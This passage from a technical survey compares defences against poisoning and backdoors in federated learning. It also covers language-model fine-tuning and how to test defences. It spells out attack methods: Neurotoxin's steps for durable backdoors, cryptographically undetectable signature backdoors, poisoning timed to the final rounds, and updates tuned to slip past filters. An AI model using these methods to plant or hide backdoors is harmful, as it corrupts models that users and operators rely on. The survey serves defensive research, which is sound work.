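of the time, where $p$ is the chance that a malicious model wins, or $m/S$ if losses match. In Basil each turn is one training step, so the last row of the table would apply to its main test. Pigeon-SL does better here, because a client in its CIFAR-10 test takes 40 training steps per turn. If 27 steps were again the limit, a single honest turn would clear this backdoor, and it would reach the finished model mainly when a malicious client trained last. That is still a one-in-five chance with four malicious clients out of 20.

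### What the checks add

With checks on 10% of steps, attack success fell to 7.2%, and clean accuracy was about 80% in both cases. The checks added 2.8% to the running time. The result is impressive given that half of the trainers were malicious, but rejecting updates explains little of it. At a 10% checking rate and 90% detection, the owner blocks only 9% of malicious steps. The rest of the effect must come from malicious trainers losing trust weight, which makes them less likely to get another turn.

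The penalty as printed looks too slow to explain the result. With 100 trainers, the owner picks each one about once in 100 steps and catches each malicious one about once in 1,100. Under this rule, the malicious trainers' share of turns should fall from 50% to only about 23% over the 10,000 steps of the main experiment. At that level, a run of 28 honest or rejected steps has a probability below 0.2%, so the backdoor should nearly always be active. The reported collapse makes more sense if each detection lowered the weight of all malicious trainers together, which a real owner couldn't do without knowing who they were. Anyone who wants to use the method should first establish how the experiment applied the penalty. Expelling a trainer after its first failed check would be a simple way to strengthen the penalty, if false alarms are rare enough.

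A bigger obstacle in federated learning is that the server cannot inspect the training data. This kind of check verifies that a trainer computed its step correctly from the batch it was supposed to use. Seddik and colleagues' trainers work on data that the owner can inspect, but in federated learning the data never leave the client, so the server has nothing to check the step against. Even if the server could check it, a client that trains faithfully on poisoned data would pass, because it has computed its update correctly.

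### Attackers who know when training ends

The defence also assumes that attackers don't know when training will stop. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who did know could poison only the final steps, leaving no time for the poison to be absorbed. These attackers would also keep their full trust weight until then. If a third of the trainers are malicious, there is a 99.98% chance that they get at least two of the last 28 turns.

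The owner in their setting can keep the end date secret, and so could the server in Pigeon-SL. Basil has no coordinator and takes the number of rounds as an input, so its clients would know in advance when training ends. The date is also hard to keep secret for a product that receives regular updates, because each release is another end date. An operator could instead have only trusted clients train in the final rounds, but how well this works depends on how quickly the backdoor fades.

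### Backdoors built to last

Most early backdoors faded within a few dozen rounds because honest clients kept changing the parameters that held them. Honest updates concentrate most of their length in a small set of parameters, and this set stays roughly the same from one round to the next. An attacker can therefore predict which parameters honest clients will change most, and *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) avoids them when inserting the backdoor.

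1. It takes the global model's latest change as an estimate of the next honest update.
2. It marks the parameters that changed most, for instance the top 1%.
3. It trains on poisoned data as usual but leaves the marked parameters alone.

On next-word prediction with Reddit comments, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attacker left, while one planted with Neurotoxin took 67 rounds. When the trigger was a single common word that honest users often type, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for the ordinary one. The server clipped updates throughout, and Neurotoxin affected clean accuracy as little as the ordinary attack did. Adding weak noise shortened the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, still about three times that of the ordinary backdoor under the same noise.

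Later attacks last longer. The attack in *SPA* (2025) makes the network represent triggered inputs similarly to real members of the target class, so honest training is less likely to undo the change. After 100 rounds of attack, its success rate stayed above 90% for the remaining 900 or so rounds of the experiment. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds under the FLAME defence, and the backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds after they left. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually declined in the same test.

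Kaur and colleagues found that attacking less often can make a backdoor last longer. One of four agencies in their system relabelled crimes filmed in low light as harmless. When that agency poisoned its updates only occasionally, the detector missed at most 57% of such crimes, compared with 77% when the attack was continuous. But with Neurotoxin's method at its lightest setting, the miss rate took 250 rounds to fall below 25% with the occasional attack and 53 with the continuous one. A detector without a backdoor would also miss some crimes in low light, so with a threshold as low as 25%, part of the apparent persistence may be ordinary error.

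These lifespans are difficult to compare. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, was created because earlier experiments differed so much in their data, attackers and measures. The lifespans also come from systems that average parallel updates, and a chain might overwrite a backdoor faster or slower. Still, the formula for selection shows how much durability matters. If a malicious model wins 1% of the time, a backdoor that survives 27 steps is active 25% of the time, while one that survives 900 steps is almost always active. Even if a malicious model wins only 0.1% of the time, the longer-lived backdoor would be active 59% of the time.

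The type of network also matters. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports an experiment in which a defender fine-tuned the last layers of backdoored CIFAR-10 models on about 500 clean images. After 20 passes over these images, attack success had fallen from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet-18 but stayed above 99% in a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Seddik and colleagues tested absorption only on a ResNet-18, the easiest of the three to clean. In the convolutional network, one pass of fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 74% to 79% but left the backdoor intact, so an operator who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

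Research on language models gives similar reasons for caution. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which backdoors survived safety training. It also cites an attack that chooses its trigger so that clean training moves the model in the same direction as the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by clean loss or any other computationally feasible test.

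Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a part to the classifier that looks for a valid signature hidden in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount, and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The two models therefore have the same loss on any dataset that a tester could put together. If both were in the same pool of candidates, no practical test that only runs the models could do better than guessing which one has the backdoor.

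Someone who can read the network's parameters might notice the added part. A second construction stays hidden even from that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker must also control the random numbers used to initialize the model. In federated learning, clients start from a shared model and send back parameters for an agreed network, so the proof doesn't show that a client could plant such a backdoor in an ordinary federated system. The proof does rule out a general test that can certify any model as clean.

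Absorption does not solve this problem in general. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can be built to survive further training by gradient descent. Whether the second kind can also be built to survive it is an open question.

### What a selection test would have to measure

The test has to measure what the attacker wants to change, which is behaviour on triggered inputs. Let $L_S(w)$ be the loss of model $w$ on clean reference data and $A_t(w)$ its attack success rate with trigger $t$. A selection rule could then choose the candidate with the lowest value of

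$$L_S(w) + \lambda \max_{t \in T} A_t(w),$$

where $T$ is the set of triggers that the tester tries and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. The difficulty is $T$, because the attacker knows the trigger and the tester doesn't.

The tester can make reasonable guesses about natural triggers. Suppose crimes filmed in the dark make up 1% of the reference data and a backdoor raises the error on them from 10% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but accuracy on dark scenes falls by 50 points. Scoring each candidate by its worst result across lighting conditions, locations and types of crime would expose this backdoor, provided the reference data contain enough labelled examples of each. This test would miss a backdoor triggered by a condition that nobody listed.

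For pixel triggers, the tester could search each candidate for a small pattern that sends many different images to the same class. Small changes can also fool clean networks, so finding such a pattern is weak evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the candidates would be more informative, since a pattern that works on only one of them is suspicious. A client could also score how a candidate differs from its predecessors, using BaFFLe's changes in error rates by class or CrowdGuard's comparison of layers. Both would fit into a pool-based method but would require more computation on every turn, and both can fail against an attacker who trains a model to pass them.

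Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to every input when the model is in use, so that a small trigger no longer has a reliable effect. The operator needs to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger to withstand it. The method also offers little protection when the trigger is a large part of the picture, such as a dark street or a green car.

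## Choosing between aggregation and sequential selection

The choice between robust aggregation and sequential selection depends mostly on whether it is safer to assume that most clients are honest or that honest models will score better than malicious ones on the available data. Neither assumption is enough to stop backdoors, so the comparison below covers backdoors separately.

### The main methods side by side

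Published results vary too much to give each method a single score. In nine tests with IID data, *FedBAP* (2025) reports backdoor success rates against FLAME of below 5% in six cases and above 80% in the other three. Against FLTrust, only one of the nine rates was below 60%. Results for untargeted attacks also depend on the attack. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Krum and the medians can handle early attacks, such as random noise and reversed updates, but that later attacks are harder to detect.

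In the table, "not shown" means that the method's main tests included no backdoor.

| Method | Condition on $f$ | Reference data | Clients' data | Trusted server | Untargeted attacks | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | None | IID for the best guarantee | Yes | Stop crude attacks, miss small shifts | Weak, up to 96% success |
| Geometric median | Malicious weight under half | None | Error grows as data differ | Yes | Stops crude attacks, misses small shifts | Misses rare-input backdoors |
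| Krum, Multi-Krum | $n \ge 2f + 3$ | None | May exclude unusual honest clients | Yes | Stop crude attacks, miss the hidden attack | Mixed |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | None | Works best with similar data | Yes | Stops the hidden attack, misses small shifts | Not shown |
| Clipping with weak noise | No fixed limit | None | No IID assumption | Yes | Limits damage per round | Stops some scaled updates, misses rare inputs |
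| FLAME | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | None | Tolerates some difference | Yes | Not its aim | Under 5% or over 80%, by attack |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit | About 100 clean examples | Must match the reference data | Yes | Strong unless the attacker knows the rule | Mixed, 2% to 100% |
| FedGreed | One honest client per round | Labelled set on the server | Similar | Yes | Strong with similar data | Not shown |
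| BaFFLe | Under half of voters | Clients' own | Several honest clients per class | Yes | Not its aim | All caught in one paper, 80% success in another |
| Voting between separate groups | Lead of more than $2f$ votes | None | Enough in every group | Yes | Certified | Certified |
| Basil | $f \le n - 2$ | Clients' own | IID, or some data shared | No | Stops noise, sign flips and the hidden attack | Not shown |
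| FedSharp | $2f \le n - 1$ | Clients' own | Tested on moderate differences | No | Stops noise and the hidden attack | Not shown |
| Pigeon-SL | $f \le n - 1$ | Labelled set sent to every client | IID | Yes | Stops flipped labels and tampering | Not shown |

Only voting has a guarantee that covers backdoors, and it requires many separately trained models.

### One hundred clients, with 33 or 60 malicious

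Suppose that there are 100 clients and that the operator wants a guarantee for the worst possible arrangement of the malicious ones.

| Method | 33 malicious | 60 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Allowed, needs 67 clients | Not allowed, needs 121 |
| Krum | Allowed, needs 69 | Not allowed, needs 123 |
| Bulyan | Not allowed, needs 135 | Not allowed, needs 243 |
| Voting between separate groups | 67 groups, which must all agree | Not allowed, needs 121 groups |
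| FedSharp | Pool of 66 models | Not allowed, needs 120 predecessors |
| Basil | Pool of 34 models | Pool of 61 models |
| Pigeon-SL | 34 groups of two or three | 61 groups of one or two |

A rule can meet its condition on $f$ and still work poorly. With $f = 33$, the trimmed mean discards 66 of the 100 values for each parameter. Chen and colleagues' lower bound on the squared gradient is then $0.97\,G^2$, compared with $0.125\,G^2$ for ten malicious clients. Under Allouah and colleagues' limit for non-IID data, a malicious share of 0.33 is tolerable only if $B^2$ is below about 1.03.

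Basil can use much smaller pools if the malicious clients' positions are random. With 60 malicious clients, a pool of 20 keeps the risk of a fatal run below 0.08%, by the union bound used earlier. An operator who accepts that risk avoids two-thirds of the overhead of a pool of 61.

With 60 malicious clients, using fewer, larger groups would not work well for Pigeon-SL, because those groups would rarely be all honest. With 61 groups, about 15 are all honest in an average round, but the server keeps the work of only one or two clients.

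### What replaces an honest majority

Basil and Pigeon-SL can tolerate 60 malicious clients only if their loss tests predict how well a model does on everyone's data.

Let $L$ be the average loss over all honest clients' data, and suppose that a tester's measured loss is always within $\varepsilon$ of it. This $\varepsilon$ includes both the difference between the tester's data and everyone else's and the randomness of a small test batch. If the pool contains an honest model $h$ and the tester picks $z$, then

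$$L(z) \le L(h) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The tester may overrate $z$ by $\varepsilon$ and underrate $h$ by $\varepsilon$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of malicious clients, so once the pool contains an honest model, adding attackers can't make the bound worse.

But the loss of $2\varepsilon$ can recur at every selection. Suppose one turn of honest training lowers $L$ by 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.002, a bad choice loses at most 0.004 of that gain, and training still makes progress. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, one bad choice can undo four turns of training, and attackers who know the tester's data could stop progress. Basil's clients face this risk on every turn and test models on small batches of their own data, while Pigeon-SL's server faces it once a round and uses a larger reference set.

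Kritharakis and colleagues tested a case in which five of ten clients were malicious, leaving no honest majority. On CIFAR-10, their loss-based method reached 64.9% accuracy under label flipping, compared with 67.0% without an attack. The trimmed mean reached 33.2% under label flipping and only 1.7% when malicious clients reversed their updates. Good reference data made up for the lack of an honest majority, but the paper tested only attacks that raise the loss.

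### What each method costs

The table uses the earlier case with 33 malicious clients, with a 2 GB model and a connection of 100 megabits per second for each client, so sending the model once takes 160 seconds. Its figures leave out training time and are based on a server connection fast enough to serve all the clients at once.

| Method | Models each client sends per round | Total data sent | Transfer time per round | Loss tests per round | Storage for models |
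|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean or Krum | 1 | 0.4 TB | 5 minutes | 0 | 200 GB on the server |
| FedGreed | 1 | 0.4 TB | 5 minutes | Up to 199 | 200 GB on the server |
| Basil, pool of 10 | 10 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 1,000 | 20 GB per client |
| Basil, pool of 34 | 34 | 6.8 TB | 4.4 hours | 3,400 | 68 GB per client |
| FedSharp, pool of 66 | 66 | 13.2 TB | 4.4 hours | Up to 6,600 | 132 GB per client |

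The ring takes 4.4 hours whatever the pool size, as long as each client sends the newest model to the next client first. The next client can then start while the others are still receiving the model. With a pool of 34, a client still spends an hour and a half of every round uploading. Clients can keep the pool on disk and load one model at a time for testing, so they don't need 68 GB of working memory.

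Comparing single rounds puts the ring at a slight disadvantage, because each ring round contains 67 honest training steps in a row. But a ring round here takes about 50 times as long as a parallel round, so the ring would still be slower even if it needed only a fifth as many rounds, as Basil did compared with UBAR.

Loss tests can also take longer than a training step. Elkordy and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds for testing a pool of ten small models and 0.006 seconds for a training step. If testing time grows in proportion to the number of models, testing 34 would take about eleven times as long as a training step. Comparing distances isn't necessarily faster. In the same measurements, UBAR's distance filter took 0.027 seconds and its loss tests took 0.012. FedSharp adds a coordinate-wise median over the whole pool and a second backward pass in every training step.

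Pigeon-SL is hard to put in the same table because clients hold only the first layers. If those layers take up 200 MB of the 2 GB model, the server would need about 61 GB for 34 copies of the remaining layers. It would also run the reference data 68 times per round, once per group for validation and once per group for the hand-over check. Clients wait little within groups because each group has at most three turns. However, the winning group's last client must send its layers to 34 other clients, which takes about nine minutes.

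### Who can see each client's contribution

Secure aggregation works with plain averaging. It also works with the geometric median and clipping if clients compute their part honestly. The median, Krum, FLTrust and FedGreed need individual updates or models. *BackFed*, which implements 17 defences, therefore assumes that the server can read every client's update.

A server can run any of these rules on hidden updates by using cryptography or trusted hardware. Raj P V and colleagues compare several such methods in their survey. Computing jointly on secret-shared updates requires a lot of computation and communication, and homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, requires a lot of computation for large models. Trusted execution environments are faster, but the operator has to trust the hardware vendor, memory is limited, and side-channel attacks can leak data. Even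 perfectly hiding the updates doesn't guarantee privacy, since the survey describes attacks that infer properties of clients' data, or recover private labels, despite secure aggregation.

Training in a ring reveals more about each client's data than aggregation does. In Basil, client 5 usually trains from client 4's model and passes on the result. Client 6 holds both models, so it can subtract one from the other, divide by the known step size, and get client 5's gradient on a single batch of private data. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from such gradients. When the pool size is 34, there are 33 other clients that can do the same subtraction, and on average 11 of them are malicious. A pool size of 61 raises the number of observers to 60. A larger pool therefore protects Basil against a larger share of malicious clients but exposes each client's gradients to more potential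 attackers.

FedSharp makes the subtraction harder because each client starts from an average of 33 privately chosen models and then takes five training steps. Its peers still receive whole models, and there are more of them.

In Pigeon-SL, the server receives the correct label for every example, which for a hospital may be a diagnosis, and each client passes its layers to the next client in the group. Park and colleagues nonetheless present split learning as more private than sending whole models to a server.

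*BackFed* objects that keeping clean reference data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This is a good objection if the data come from clients who expected to keep them private, but not if volunteers or employees create the data for this purpose.

### Combining a robust rule with selection

Using a robust rule inside each group and then selecting between the groups nearly halves the number of groups needed when 60 of 100 clients are malicious. Pigeon-SL needs 61 groups, but 33 groups of three (one with a fourth member) are enough if each group takes a median, because an attacker would need two malicious clients in every group, or 66 in all.

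Selection between groups still relies on clean loss, so the aggregation rule within each group has to protect against backdoors, as Krum did within the pools used by García-Márquez and colleagues.

Secure aggregation also works within groups if each group takes a plain average. The server can then apply a median or a loss test to the group averages. But selection requires many small groups, which weakens privacy. In a group of three, for example, two malicious clients can subtract their own updates from the total and learn exactly what the third one sent.

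A ring can also be divided into groups. With five groups of 20 and a pool of 19, Elkordy and colleagues' formula for Basil+ gives a failure probability of about 5 in 10 billion with 33 malicious clients, and 0.08% with 60. Each client also sends fewer models than it would in a single ring with the full guarantee. Whether grouping saves time depends on how often the groups merge their models. By the paper's timing formula, one lap in each group followed by a merge takes as long as 114 model transfers, compared with 100 for one lap of a single ring. Five laps followed by a merge take as long as 194 transfers, compared with 500 for five laps of a single ring.

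Clipping could also be used with sequential selection. Before adopting the winning model, the server would scale down the model's difference from the previous global model to a norm of at most $\tau$. To move the global model to a backdoored model at distance $D$, an attacker would then have to win at least $D/\tau$ rounds instead of one. If $\tau$ were too small, clipping would also slow progress from honest winners. Park and colleagues didn't test anything similar.

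### Millions of phones

A ring is impractical for phones. If 1,000 of them took turns of one minute each, a lap would take almost 17 hours. Basil also requires a fixed list of clients. Phones on the list can drop out and return, but Elkordy and colleagues' method does not cover new participants.

The operator has a server and will probably want secure aggregation, so robust aggregation over groups looks like the best choice. Suppose 0.1% of phones are malicious and the server draws 1,000 per round. The chance of drawing more than seven malicious phones in at least one of 500 rounds is about 0.5%. The server can divide the phones into 15 groups of 66 or 67, use secure aggregation in each, and take the median of the 15 averages. Seven malicious phones can corrupt at most seven averages, which leaves an honest majority. The server can also clip the group averages, even though secure aggregation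 hides the individual updates.

This design depends on keeping fake accounts out. If 10% of participants are fake, a group of 67 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one, so almost every group average could be corrupted. The operator would then have to apply a robust rule to individual updates, either by giving up secure aggregation or by running the rule on hidden updates. Even with few malicious phones, this design alone may not stop a backdoor.

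### Ten hospitals

For a consortium of ten hospitals planning for two malicious members, the size requirements rule out only Bulyan, which needs eleven members. Basil needs a pool of three, FedSharp a pool of four, and Pigeon-SL three groups. Passing a 2 GB model around all ten hospitals takes about 27 minutes plus training time, so waiting isn't a serious problem either.

The bigger problem is that a hospital with unusual patients gives a poor loss test for everyone else's models, which makes Basil a risky choice. Basil would also let two other hospitals see each hospital's gradients. A trimmed mean or Multi-Krum with $f$ set to 1 or 2 is a better starting point, with nearest-neighbour mixing if patients differ a lot between hospitals. In Kritharakis and colleagues' tests with ten clients, both rules lost little accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 67.3%,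 Multi-Krum 66.6% and the trimmed mean 66.4%, while Krum reached only 60.3%.

Krum may still be worth the loss if backdoors are the main worry. In experiments on predicting faults in aircraft engines, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found that Krum cut the backdoor's success rate by about a factor of ten, while the median left it at 49.8%. Krum's results varied a lot between training runs under untargeted attacks but were much more consistent against the backdoor. Other backdoors have got past Krum, so these results don't justify relying on it alone.

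Ten hospitals could run the aggregation rule in a trusted execution environment, since the server would handle only 20 GB of updates. If they can agree on a labelled dataset that represents every site, scoring updates on it is also a good option. It would protect them against attacks that raise the loss, even if half the members were malicious.

### A sensor network without a server

Sequential selection is most promising for a fixed set of devices that have no trusted server and collect similar data. Such devices are also likely to use small models. The network in Basil's CIFAR-10 tests takes up 0.47 MB, so storing a pool of 34 models takes 16 MB, which is feasible for a small computer but not for the simplest sensors.

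Basil with a pool of $f + 1$ is the natural choice if the links are reliable and up to 60% of the sensors could be malicious. Sending 34 copies uses a lot of battery power, although one radio broadcast can reach every successor in range. If an attacker can't choose positions on the ring, a pool of 10 or 20 saves most of that energy. FedSharp makes sense when transmissions add noise to the models and most sensors are honest, but Sinha and colleagues list strongly non-IID data as an open problem.

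If sensors in different places record very different data, neither method has a dependable loss test. Fang and colleagues' BALANCE is then a safer choice because it doesn't use one, though the evidence for it on such data comes from tests with only four malicious clients out of 20. When the data are very different and most clients are malicious, there is no convincing evidence that any of these serverless methods works, and the operator would do better to provide a trusted reference dataset or keep more of the malicious devices out.

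## Testing a defence before relying on it

Published results can narrow the choice of defence, but an operator has to test how a defence performs with its own clients, data and model. Copying the setup of a typical paper is likely to overstate how well the defence works. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30% used only MNIST, about half gave clients IID data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.

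### A test in five steps

1. Fix the threat model. Write down how many clients may be malicious, whether they control their updates or only their data, what they know, and whether they want to lower accuracy or plant a backdoor. Set the pass marks now too, before any results can influence them.
2. Train without an attack, once with the defence and once without it. The difference in clean accuracy is the price of the defence when nobody attacks. If the server holds reference data, train a model on those data alone as well.
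3. Run standard attacks, such as A Little Is Enough and model replacement. Run each one against the undefended system first, because an attack that does no harm there can't show that the defence works.
4. Give the attackers the defence's rule and settings, and let them tune their updates against it.
5. Go past the assumptions. Add malicious clients until there are more than $f$, make the clients' data more different, and sample clients at the rate planned for the real system.

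Skipping the check in step 3 can make any defence look good. One of Khan and colleagues' tests used a language task with over 300,000 clients, and an untargeted attack had no effect even on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of them were malicious. When 20% of clients were malicious, a similar attack hardly affected a trimmed mean on MNIST but lowered accuracy by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

The training algorithm also affects how much damage an attack does. When clients sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, the attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, which needed only 50 rounds, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Testing a defence with the slower algorithm may therefore overstate how much it would help with federated averaging.

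Step 4 can reverse the verdict on a defence. The filter FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction. Khan and colleagues had malicious clients send the predicted update plus a change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. In one MNIST test with 20% malicious clients, FLDetector caught none of them and removed 45% of the honest clients. Against Basil or Pigeon-SL, the equivalent attacker would train a backdoored model until its loss on clean data was lower than the honest models' losses.

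For step 5, results for a trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST show how much the data split matters. When clients' data differed moderately (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), an attack lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%. When the data differed greatly (parameter 0.1), it lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%. Accuracy without an attack differed by only two points between the splits, so testing without an attack would not have revealed how much more vulnerable the second split was.

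A test that samples clients at random needs a full-length run, because a round with a malicious majority occurs only occasionally. That never happens if the tester makes exactly 20% of the clients malicious in every round.

### What to record

A test should record attack success rate as well as clean accuracy in every round. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models across 16 clients without a server. One malicious client planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a secret word. For about the first ten of 24 rounds, the honest clients' models looked the same as in a run without an attack. The backdoor then spread quickly, so a test that stopped before then would have missed it. Recording only the last round would miss a backdoor that was active only in earlier rounds, perhaps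 in a version that users had already received.

In a serverless system, an average over the clients' models can hide the worst one. In one such setting without a defence, the backdoor's success rate averaged 48% among the attacker's neighbours but reached 78% in the worst-affected honest client. Overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on some classes. When Khan and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as the others, a trimmed mean under attack had an overall accuracy of 48% but an average accuracy per class of only 27%.

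Testers should count a filter's false alarms separately for each client. A filter that wrongly removes 5% of the updates from 20 honest clients may be dropping each client's updates occasionally or, worse, excluding one hospital in every round. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* that FoolsGold gave one of five honest clients almost no weight in most rounds. Its accuracy on news articles was still within two points of the best method's, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

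Testing a defence requires several random seeds because a backdoor may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Biswas and colleagues tested an existing filter, AlignIns, with three seeds and reported an average attack success rate of 23% with a standard deviation of 37 points. Two runs near 2% and one near 66% would give those figures. Three seeds are too few to find an occasional failure reliably. If a defence fails in a fifth of all runs, it has a 51% chance of passing three in a row, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

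### What ByzFL automates

González and colleagues built ByzFL, an open-source Python library that automates much of this work for robust aggregation. The user lists client counts, data splits, aggregation rules and attacks in one configuration file. The library then trains a model for every combination, plots accuracy over time, and draws heatmaps showing how results vary with the share of malicious clients and how much clients' data differ.

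Its rules include the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Multi-Krum and centred clipping, with optional bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. It also has versions of A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires that are tuned by testing a range of strengths and keeping the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. This tuning covers part of step 4. Users can also try a rule on a few numbers without training a model.

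To make its heatmaps, ByzFL takes the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these values. Reporting the worst attack is sensible, but using the highest accuracy hides any later damage. Average accuracy over the last rounds would be a better measure.

ByzFL's published lists include no backdoor attacks and omit FLAME, Basil and group selection, so the user would have to add these. Zhang, Liu and colleagues developed a broader benchmark with more than 32 attacks and defences, covering poisoned data and manipulated updates.

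### Backdoor leakage in long training

A defence that removes most malicious updates may only delay a backdoor. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) called this backdoor leakage in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They trained models for 12,000 rounds with 50 clients per round, 3% of them malicious. That is about 18,000 malicious updates, so even a filter that caught 95% would let about 900 through.

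Every existing defence tested eventually failed, including FLAME, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, and clipping with noise. Attack success approached 100% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny-ImageNet. With 15% of clients malicious, attacks on CIFAR-10 reached success rates of 76% to 94% within 1,200 rounds.

The shadow learning defence relies on the fact that a model can learn its main task before it learns the backdoor. On the digits with 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor first, so the method also filters clients.

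1. The server trains a main model on all updates, without a defence.
2. Once this model has learned the class that the attacker is targeting, the server starts a second "shadow" model on filtered updates. It stops training the shadow model when accuracy on that class levels off.
3. When the system is in use, the main model answers first. If it predicts the targeted class, the shadow model makes the final decision.

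Over 12,000 rounds, this kept attack success at about 3% or less on all four datasets. If the server doesn't know the targeted class, it can train a shadow model for each suspected class.

The filter works best if clients send the server their average internal features for the targeted class. When clients instead sent one average over all their data, and the data was handwriting from different people, attack success rose to 57% with 15% malicious clients. It reached 75% in another test, where honest clients had very few examples of the targeted class. The threat model also assumes that malicious clients train correctly on their poisoned data, which excludes model replacement.

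In a later study by Biswas and colleagues, a backdoor spread only after a delay. This is evidence that a defence can pass an early test and still fail later, though their training lasted only 24 rounds. A test should run for as long as the operator will keep training the same model. For a product with regular updates, that may be far longer than the few hundred rounds in most experiments.

### How far results on images carry over to language models

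In federated fine-tuning, clients usually leave a pretrained language model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. An adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model can have about 17 million parameters, not many more than a ResNet-18, so size alone is no reason to dismiss the image results. Adapters also make sequential methods more practical because they are faster to send. At 100 megabits per second, the transfers for one lap of 100 clients would take about 11 minutes with an 80 MB adapter, compared with 4.4 hours with a 2 GB model.

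The defences did badly in the most relevant comparison. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 7B models for 20 rounds with ten clients, four of them malicious. The table shows results in percent for Llama-2 with a backdoor that produces negative answers. The five attacks use different kinds of triggers.

| Attack | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLAME | Malicious updates FLAME removed | Honest updates FLAME removed |
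|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71 | 77 | 8 | 61 |
| CTBA | 92 | 84 | 31 | 40 |
| MTBA | 53 | 71 | 11 | 53 |
| Sleeper | 44 | 49 | 14 | 51 |
| VPI | 81 | 88 | 31 | 43 |

FLAME made four of the five attacks more successful, because it removed a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones. The small number of clients may be part of the cause. FLAME's cluster needs at least six members here, so it can exclude every attacker only if all six honest clients are in it. The geometric median also did badly, with attack success rates of 47% to 91%.

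Chen, Xu and colleagues' own filter looks for updates that are unusually similar to each other. It removed at least 92% of malicious updates in these tests and at most 5% of honest ones. When clients' data were very different, however, it caught only 56% of malicious updates in the Sleeper attack. Like FoolsGold, the filter relies on malicious updates resembling each other, so attackers who varied their updates might avoid it.

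The paper's clean results are hard to trust. Plain averaging has a reported perplexity of about 256,000, and perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between. None of the three models has a vocabulary that large, so by this measure the model did worse than random guessing. A run without an attack would have shown whether the problem was in the training or the measurement.

Attack success on language models also needs to be compared with a baseline without the trigger. In a test of jailbreaks, which aim to make a model answer harmful requests, Llama-2 complied 48% of the time with a trigger and 44% without one, so most of the 48% cannot be attributed to the trigger.

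Li, Cai and colleagues tested their method on sorting text into topics, using models of about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters with five honest and two malicious clients. It scored 61.1% on questions from Yahoo! Answers with the smaller model, compared with 60.4% for FoolsGold and 54.1% for Multi-Krum. The main comparison includes neither plain averaging nor a run without an attack, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack did. It also leaves out the backdoor success rate.

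Biswas and colleagues' loss measurements are the most useful result for judging sequential selection. On clean text, their undefended, backdoored Llama-2 models had an average loss of 1.236, compared with 1.239 when an idealised filter removed every malicious adapter. With Qwen3-8B on the same dataset, the losses were 1.375 and 1.386. A rule that kept the system with the lower loss would have chosen the backdoored one both times.

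Their defence, CHORUS, instead tests how adapters behave. Each client prompts a neighbour's adapter with an example in which a made-up trigger leads to a refusal, then counts how often the adapter copies the refusal. Backdoored adapters do so more often than clean ones. Another test checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal sentence. Clients pool their evidence.

CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in the main tests and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones, but training took three to four times as long. It assumes that most of each client's neighbours are honest. Its test checks for refusals, so a backdoor that inserts insecure code would need a different test.

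These experiments suggest that, as with image models, robust rules can miss a backdoor and clean loss may not reveal one. They don't justify reusing particular success rates or thresholds from image models. The three papers tested neither Basil nor group selection, and 20 to 50 rounds are too few to measure slow leakage.

### The missing head-to-head test

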